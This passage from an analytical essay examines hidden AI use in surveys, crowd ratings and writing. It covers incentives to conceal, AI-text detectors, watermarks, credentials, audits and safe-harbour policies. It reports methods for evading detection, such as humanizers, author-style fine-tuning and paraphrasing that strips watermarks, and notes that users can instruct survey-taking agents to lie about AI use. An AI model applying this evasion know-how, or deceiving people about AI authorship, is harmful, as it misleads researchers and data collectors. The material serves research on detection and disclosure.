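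Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, used a stricter test for AI use in a mid-2025 survey of 250 people about drones and privacy. They flagged anyone who admitted using AI, who both copied survey text and pasted in outside text, or who pasted at least as many times as there were open questions. The test flagged 8% of the basic group on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk group had closely related internet addresses, so a single operation may have been behind some of these responses.

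The flagged answers were longer and more alike. When asked how drone operators should treat their data, 29.6% of the other participants wanted it deleted, compared with 11.1% of those flagged. This comparison is largely between two platforms, because 41 of the 46 flagged participants came from Mechanical Turk, where only eight of the basic group were not flagged. The gap therefore may not reflect a difference between human and AI opinion.

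AI can also affect the answers of people who don't use it. Rilla and colleagues suggest that participants in a trust game may behave differently if they suspect their partner is a chatbot. Disclosure by AI users wouldn't correct this, because the people whose answers changed didn't use AI.

### What a participant gains by admitting it

If the freelancer joins a study that bans AI, she usually has to confirm that she followed the rule before she gets paid. Admitting that she broke it may lose her access to future studies as well as the fee. Xu and Malkin, like many researchers, accepted only people with approval ratings above 98%, so two rejected submissions out of 100 would exclude her. Like a paid rater, she would lose as much by admitting that she used AI as by getting caught.

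Researchers can't easily penalize workers who lie about using AI. The evidence is often too weak to justify refusing pay, and Velutharambath and colleagues raise the ethical problem of punishing workers on unreliable signals. Xu and Malkin paid all participants, including those they suspected of using AI. They add that Prolific's complicated rules on rejecting work protect participants but probably lead researchers to report less AI use than they find.

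The law adds little incentive for participants to disclose AI use. Taking money on a false promise could be fraud, but prosecutors are unlikely to pursue someone over a $1.25 payment. In April 2025, US prosecutors charged eight people over an alleged $10 million worth of fabricated survey data, but that case concerned companies selling data in bulk.

Removing the penalty for AI use doesn't reliably get people to admit it. Xu and Malkin told participants that their answer about AI use would not affect their pay, and none of the 150 on Prolific admitted any. Only five of those 150 looked suspicious, though, so this is weak evidence that people lie even when the truth won't reduce their pay. They may not have believed the promise, or the flags may have been wrong. On Mechanical Turk, 38.8% of the basic group said they had used AI, but some of them may have been clicking at random. The researchers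 asked a second Prolific group to agree not to use AI, and flagged nobody in it. The drop from four people to none could easily be chance.

AI agents disclosed AI use more readily. When Xu and Malkin had commercial agents take the same surveys in February 2026, the agents reported AI use in 61 of the 63 surveys they completed. Google's agent refused every survey, and Anthropic's refused any survey that asked for answers without AI. A user can instruct an agent to lie, as Westwood did, but some participants may not bother.

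A researcher could instead pay for honesty, but not with a flat $1 for admitting AI use, because people who used none could claim it too. Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) avoided this problem in *When an AI Judges Your Work*. They paid 208 people on Prolific to write captions for 20 images, then asked whether they had used a tool like ChatGPT, and 13 said yes. Next, they offered participants $1 for correctly predicting whether detection software would classify any of their captions as AI-generated, and 29 predicted that it would.

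Suppose a participant used ChatGPT and thinks the detector has an 80% chance of flagging it. Admitting it earns her 80 cents on average, compared with 20 cents for denying it. Someone who wrote every caption herself does better by saying she didn't use AI, unless she expects the detector to flag her work anyway. The bonus therefore discourages false confessions as well as false denials.

But the two questions covered different things. Three of the original 13 changed their answer to no, perhaps because they had used AI without taking any wording from it. One participant had only asked ChatGPT what an umbrella in a picture was for, which is AI assistance but leaves nothing for a detector to find. The paid question reached only half of the 26 people who had pasted text into nearly every caption. Everyone answered the unpaid question first, so being asked twice might explain part of the increase.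 A proper test would randomly assign people to one question or the other and compare their answers with screen recordings.

In the same experiment, participants who expected ChatGPT to grade their captions pasted text into 20.1% of them, compared with 10.4% for those who expected a graduate student to grade them. Researchers who save money by having AI check answers may therefore receive answers with more AI-generated text.

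### Is an unaided person still the right comparison?

If most people now work with AI, comparing an AI system with people who work without it may seem artificial. An employer choosing between the system and a programmer wants to know how it compares with the programmer as she normally works. Forbidding her usual tools makes the system look better than it would in practice. METR's experience suggests that an unaided group also becomes unrepresentative, because the most enthusiastic AI users decline to take part.

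Another difficulty, raised by Becker and colleagues, is that people who rely on AI may lose some of their unaided skill. Suppose a programmer used to need 60 minutes for a task without AI, now needs 80 because she is out of practice, and needs 50 with AI. A trial today would show AI reducing her time by 37.5%, although the reduction from her original 60 minutes is only 17%.

Researchers still have good reasons to keep an unaided group. The score of a person with a chatbot changes whenever the chatbot does, so a baseline from January may be useless by June. An unaided baseline lets researchers compare models released years apart. Some questions also require an unaided group. To find out whether AI helps novices do something dangerous in biology, researchers need to know what novices could do without it. Comparing novices who have a new model with novices who have an older one would show only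 the risk the new model adds, even if the older model had already created most of the total risk. Opinion surveys also need unaided answers if the aim is to learn what respondents themselves think.

Where resources allow, researchers can include both comparisons. *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) did this with teams checking whether social science results could be reproduced. Teams with AI assistance did no better than teams without it. Secret AI use in the human-only teams would push a trial towards the same result, so researchers using this design especially need to know whether the unaided group used AI. If 30% of that group used AI without saying so, its score would not measure how people perform either without AI or when working as they normally do.

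## Checking human origin without relying on people's word

A researcher who suspects that some of her control group used AI can ask them, but those with the most to lose from admitting it have the most reason to lie. Checking the work itself raises q, the chance that hidden AI use comes to light, and can let honest people prove their claim. In the earlier example of five writers and an editor, the writer who used no AI earned no more than the others because anyone could type "I used no AI". If a check could confirm her statement, the editor would pay her more, and the others would lose money by staying silent.

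A careless check can make disclosure less honest. AI users and innocent people both answer truthfully only if the disclosure penalty d lies between e × s and q × s, where e is the chance that an innocent person is accused and the accusation is upheld. If a check raises e as much as q, innocent people have more reason to protect themselves by falsely declaring AI use.

### Detectors and base rates

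Suppose a collector buys 1,000 articles, 300 of them AI-made, and her detector catches 80% of AI text and wrongly flags 2% of human text. It flags 240 AI articles and 14 human ones. If she rejects them all, 60 of the 746 articles she accepts are still AI-made. The AI-made share falls from 30% to about 8%, but 14 honest writers face an accusation.

If only 30 of the 1,000 articles were AI-made, the same detector would catch 24 of them and flag about 19 human articles, so nearly half of the flagged articles would be human-written. To judge how far to trust a flag, she therefore needs to know roughly how common AI use is, as well as how accurate the detector is.

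The best detectors now wrongly flag human writing far less often than this. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut et al., 2026) tested several on 36,427 documents from 24 public datasets. The commercial detector Pangram 4.1 caught 97% of fully AI-generated texts and flagged none of 9,687 human texts in English. Google's general-purpose model Gemini 4 Carbon, given only a simple prompt, also caught 97% and flagged one human text. One of the researchers works for Pangram and another for Google, but when Visokay and colleagues ran Pangram 4 on 20,100 web pages from before chatbots were common, it flagged only two.

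Missed AI text is a bigger problem, and the miss rate depends on how someone produced the text. In June 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI tested detectors on passages from short prompts and on passages in which AI imitated a particular author. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026), Nakajima and Mizuno had 23 models reduce scientific abstracts to key points and expand those points back into abstracts. *SnapJudge* (2026) covers mathematical proofs. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues put AI-rewritten abstracts through a "humanizer", a program designed to evade detectors. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon trained ChatGPT further, or fine-tuned it, on individual authors' complete works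 and had it write in each author's style.

All of them tested Pangram, though in different versions, and it flagged almost no text that was known to be human.

| AI text | Source | Share that Pangram missed |
|---|---|---|
| Passages from a short prompt | Epoch AI | 0% |
| Fully AI-generated documents | Desai and colleagues | 3% |
| Passages imitating an author | Epoch AI | 10% overall, 25% for scientific writing |
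| Rewritten scientific abstracts | Nakajima and Mizuno | 6.5% to 79.8%, depending on the model |
| Mathematical proofs | *SnapJudge* | 68% |
| Abstracts put through a humanizer | Karr and colleagues | Over 96% |
| Excerpts from fine-tuned models | Chakrabarty and colleagues | 97% |

Fine-tuning is also cheap. Chakrabarty and colleagues put the median cost at $81 per author, including 100,000 words of output. Suppose the freelancer has enough old articles to train a model on, and her editor uses a detector that catches 3% of its text. If getting caught would lose her $3,000 in future commissions, hiding the AI use costs her $90 on average. Fine-tuning brings the total to $171, far less than the $400 she would lose by disclosing. In the collector's batch, a 3% catch rate would leave contamination almost unchanged at about 30%. The fine-tuning test dates from 2025, so current detectors may do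 better, but the proofs defeated a 2026 version.

A detector can also suddenly stop working when a new model comes out. Nakajima and Mizuno trained detectors on text from each company's past models. One detector caught over 99% of rewrites by the last model of one generation but only 3.8% of those by the first model of the next, whose vocabulary differed sharply. Running a separate detector for each of the 23 models caught nearly all the rewrites but also flagged 12% of human-written abstracts. A single detector trained on all 23 models flagged under 1% of human-written abstracts but missed a third of the newest model's rewrites.

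Detectors can also penalise people who used AI only to improve their prose. When Karr and colleagues had AI refine published abstracts, Pangram flagged 64–80% of the results and GPTZero, another commercial detector, flagged 38–49%. They conclude that honest editing carries a higher risk of punishment than a disguised AI draft. But they asked the AI for a rewrite, so it produced much of the wording. When the chairs of one track at the machine learning conference NeurIPS (2026) had AI proofread and lightly copyedit ten passages, Pangram flagged none.

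The way people use a detector can easily undo its low error rate. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports that GPTZero's false positives rise about tenfold if the user counts "mixed" and low-confidence verdicts as AI. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, suggest setting a maximum tolerable error rate before choosing a detector. Only Pangram kept its accuracy when they limited false positives to 0.5%. According to Chicago Booth, the commercial detectors they tested did worse on passages under 50 words, so these detectors are a poor check on short survey answers.

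### Watermarks and credentials

A watermark can identify AI writing even when it reads like human writing. The scheme in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) uses a secret key and the preceding word to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words, then nudges the model towards green ones. Someone with the key can later count the green words. If half the vocabulary is green at each step, a person who writes 200 words will use about 100 green ones by chance, and the odds of reaching 140 are below one in ten million. Google's SynthID-Text works similarly.

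Such a mark survives light editing because most of the words remain. In *ByteMark* (2026), SynthID's detector still separated marked text from human text almost perfectly after 15% of the words were randomly deleted. Paraphrasing replaces the words that carry the signal. *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026) reports that 58 of 59 detectable SynthID marks disappeared after a paraphrase. The detector also flagged 10 of 184 paraphrased human texts (5.4%), too high a rate to justify accusing anyone on that evidence alone.

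Image watermarks have a similar weakness. *Are Watermarked Images Editable?* (2026) tested three kinds, and all of them survived compression and blurring. But after bedroom pictures were edited with one AI tool, only 16–24% of their watermarks were still detectable.

A credential is a record attached to a file that lists the device or program that made the file and any later edits. A digital signature makes tampering with the record detectable. The main standard, Content Credentials, can support a claim of human origin as well as reveal AI, because a camera can sign a photograph when someone takes it. The signature proves that the camera took the picture, but the picture could be of a screen showing an AI image.

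Credentials are easy to lose. The Washington Post posted an AI video with credentials on eight social platforms, and none of the platforms kept them, according to a copy of its report in the AI Incident Database. Platforms also read different parts of the standard. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media* notes that Pinterest recognised OpenAI's credentials but not Google's.

A missing mark or credential is therefore weak evidence of human origin. An unmarked article may come from a person, from a model that doesn't watermark its output, or from a paraphraser. Samsung's Galaxy S25 phones added credentials only to pictures edited with AI, according to PetaPixel's *Thanks to a Disjointed Rollout, C2PA Content Credentials Look Stuck* (2025). An ordinary photograph from such a phone looks the same to a collector as an AI image that has lost its credential.

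Collectors of text also have no equivalent of a camera's signature. Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) argued in *Data Authenticity, Consent, & Provenance for AI are all broken* that no complete system for tracing training data existed, and they called for a common standard that creators, developers and regulators would all support.

### Drafts, recordings and human-authored marks

Another approach is to check how someone worked. NeurIPS required papers in its 2026 position paper track to be substantially human-written. After running Pangram on 969 submissions, the chairs rejected 178 outright. In another 123 cases, they gave the authors a chance to prove that they had followed the rule. The authors had to supply a version history showing the paper before AI edited it, just after that, and as submitted, with an analysis showing that the AI had added no new substance. An honest author who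 hadn't kept her drafts would struggle to do this. The chairs expect such records to become standard.

Drafts are weaker evidence of human authorship than they appear, because a chatbot can write a rough version as easily as a polished one. A keystroke log is harder to fake and shows that someone typed the text with pauses and corrections, but that person might have been copying chatbot output from a phone. Supervising people in a room without phones largely prevents this, though it is much more practical for a two-hour rating session than for writing a novel.

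These methods also intrude on privacy. A keystroke log contains the sentences a writer deleted and anything personal she typed in the same window, and a journalist's early drafts may name confidential sources. As a compromise, writers could keep their own records and show them only when someone challenges the work.

Random audits reduce the cost further. If an audit exposes hidden AI use 90% of the time, and exposure costs the freelancer $3,000, her editor needs to audit only about 15% of articles for hiding it to cost her more, on average, than the $400 penalty for disclosing it.

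Certification schemes usually check much less. The *Human Authored FAQ* from the Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, describes a mark for books whose text is human-written, apart from trivial amounts of AI text. The author signs an agreement that the book qualifies, verifies her identity and pays $10 per title if she isn't a Guild member. The Guild then lists the title in a public database. It doesn't vet the books because it knows of no truly reliable test for AI text, but it limits how many new titles an author can register in a year, which makes mass registration harder.

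The publishing expert Jane Friedman objects that "certification without some kind of independent verification is not meaningful" (Friedman, in *My Concerns About the Authors Guild Human Authored Certification*). The Guild replies that publishers also rely on authors' signed promises without checking them, and that it can sue for trademark infringement. The mark therefore raises the penalty, s, but does little for the chance of exposure, q. If the mark brings a book an extra $500 in sales and a false claim would cost the author $20,000 if exposed, lying still pays when the chance of exposure is below 2.5%.

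Another certifier, interviewed in Writer Beware's *Dear Author, Are You Human?*, checks that authors have a genuine social media presence and that their books are on sale. It would ask for proof of copyright if a reader complained, but none of these checks shows whether a human wrote the text.

The public database is still useful to a collector because it contains positive claims of human origin, which few other records do. The meaning of those claims varies slightly, but the difference matters little to someone collecting human wording. The Authors Guild's *Clarifications Regarding the Human Authored Certification Terms* explains that the Guild removed "brainstorming" and "outlining" from its definition because an AI's detailed outline could replace human creativity. Wiggin's *AI and Copyright* reports that the British version still permits brainstorming.

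### Comparing workers' answers

Ratings need a different kind of check, because a choice between two answers has no writing style or drafts to examine. Peer prediction scores workers by comparing their answers with one another's, without knowing which answers are correct. Ordinary versions reward agreement, so they also reward workers who copy the same chatbot. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) fixes this by having the requester ask a chatbot the same questions.

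Suppose workers choose between answers A and B on 200 questions. The requester's chatbot picks A on 100 of them and B on the rest. She takes the first 100 and calculates each worker's score in three steps:

1. She counts how often the worker and a colleague gave the same answer to the same question.
2. She pairs the worker's answers with the colleague's answers to *different* questions from the same 100 and counts how often they match by chance.
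3. She subtracts the second rate from the first.

Ann and Ben answer 100 questions honestly. Each picks A on 60 and B on 40, and they agree on 80. Their answers to different questions match about 52% of the time, so Ann scores 80 minus 52, or 28 points. Cara copies the chatbot, which answers A every time. She agrees with Ben on 60% of the same questions, but she also matches 60% of his answers to different questions, so she scores zero. If Dan copies the chatbot too, he and Cara match 100% of the time in both comparisons, so both score zero.

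The requester then does the same for the questions on which her chatbot chose B. If she had scored all 200 questions together, Cara and Dan would have scored 50, because they would have agreed on every question but on only half of the mismatched pairs. Ann and Ben would have scored about 30 if their answers to the second half mirrored those to the first. Separating the questions by the chatbot's answer removes the agreement that comes from copying it and leaves the agreement that comes from what people noticed themselves.

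Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 10,461 human comparisons of chatbot answers. They replaced some workers with simulated cheats, who copied GPT-4, guessed, or nearly always gave the most common answer. The method scored a real worker above a cheat about 85% of the time on average, compared with 65–70% for four other methods. When workers judged whether social media comments were offensive, the rates were 94% for the method and 92% for the best alternatives.

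The method costs little and doesn't require anyone to record a worker's screen. In some cases, the requester needed chatbot answers to only a fifth of the questions. But she needs several people to answer each question, and the method works best if she uses the same chatbot as the cheats. It may miss a worker who blends her own opinion with the chatbot's. An honest rater with unusual tastes could also score badly, since she rarely agrees with her colleagues. A bad score is therefore a better reason to check someone's work more closely than to withhold her pay.

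### Making honesty cheaper

Better checks raise the expected penalty for hiding AI use. An organisation can also lower d, the penalty for admitting it, for example by offering a safe harbour, a promise not to punish people who disclose. This assumes that fear of punishment is their main reason for hiding AI use, that they believe the promise, and that the organisation controls most of the penalty. A journal, for example, controls whether it accepts a paper but not what readers think of it.

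NeurIPS offered a partial safe harbour to authors who disclosed AI use. It rejected any paper in which the AI detector Pangram flagged at least 90% of the passages, but lowered the threshold to 50% for authors who had denied using AI or declared nothing. The chairs rejected 22 papers under the 50% rule. The policy that authors saw when they submitted didn't mention these thresholds, so the rule can't have influenced their declarations, though it may influence next year's. *ICLR, LLM-Generated Reviews, and What the Data Shows* (r02b) reports that ICLR, another machine learning conference, announced that extensive undisclosed AI use could lead to rejection. ICLR's 64% disclosure rate is not clear evidence that the warning worked.

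A safe harbour for light AI use can be abused, because someone can submit a paper written entirely by a chatbot and declare that the chatbot only polished her prose. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) makes this objection in its title. A safe harbour for all declared use avoids the problem. A data collector can offer one because she needs an accurate label more than a ban, but a publisher that wants only human writing can't.

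Accurate detectors make safe harbours more practical. In the earlier example, innocent people facing a 2% chance of a false accusation would tick the AI box unless ticking it cost them more than $60. At a 0.01% chance, that threshold falls to 30 cents, and the time it takes to fill in a short form about which tool they used would probably be worth more than that to them.

A writer can also disclose AI use confidentially to a platform or an independent body, which keeps her name from readers and clients but tells data collectors which texts to exclude. This helps if the penalty for disclosure comes mainly from readers and clients, and if she trusts the recipient to keep the secret. Amazon keeps writers' declarations private but doesn't promise to share them with collectors. Readers may reasonably object that confidential disclosure informs AI developers but not them.

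Removing names may not protect writers either. Desai and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 about 15,000 anonymous peer reviews from 2020 that had never been public, and it correctly named the reviewer for 55% of them. It also identified the username behind 69% of comments by very active Reddit users. A collector who received an "anonymous" text with a note admitting AI use could sometimes identify its author with one prompt.

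If the collector only needs to know how common AI use is, she can avoid this risk with randomised response, which the statistician Stanley Warner introduced in 1965. In one version, each of 1,000 raters privately tosses a coin. Those who get heads say they used AI, whether or not they did, and the rest answer honestly. If 650 say yes, about 500 did so because of the coin, so about 150 of the other 500, or 30%, used AI. Nobody can tell whether any particular rater who said yes used AI. The estimate would let a developer correct for AI's effect on the average preference for long answers, but not remove the copied ratings.

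The third option is to pay for AI-assisted work in a separate channel. This assumes that buyers want both kinds of work and that workers will choose the right channel. At 10 cents a task, the crowd worker in the earlier example would earn $60 in ten hours by hand or $180 by copying a chatbot. If a second channel paid 4 cents for each declared AI rating, she would earn $72 there in the same time. If getting caught costs her $500, cheating would earn her more on average than working honestly when the chance of exposure is below 21.6%, compared with 24% without the second channel. The temptation barely falls because workers can still earn more by passing off AI work as human.

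For books, the price gap between human and AI work could be very large. The $81 that Chakrabarty and colleagues spent per author was about 0.3% of what the writers in their study would charge for a novel-length manuscript, which implies a fee of roughly $27,000. The $81 leaves out the work of turning raw output into a coherent novel. Editors also can't rely on taste to tell human and AI writing apart. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports that trained writers preferred human excerpts to those from ordinary prompting 82.7% of the time, but preferred the fine-tuned model's excerpts to human ones 62% of the time. If a publisher paid $27,000 for a human novel and $1,000 for a declared AI one, and exposure cost the author $30,000, hiding AI use would be profitable unless the chance of exposure were above about 87%. Separate channels are therefore more practical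 for ratings, where a company can afford to supervise the human channel, than for novels.
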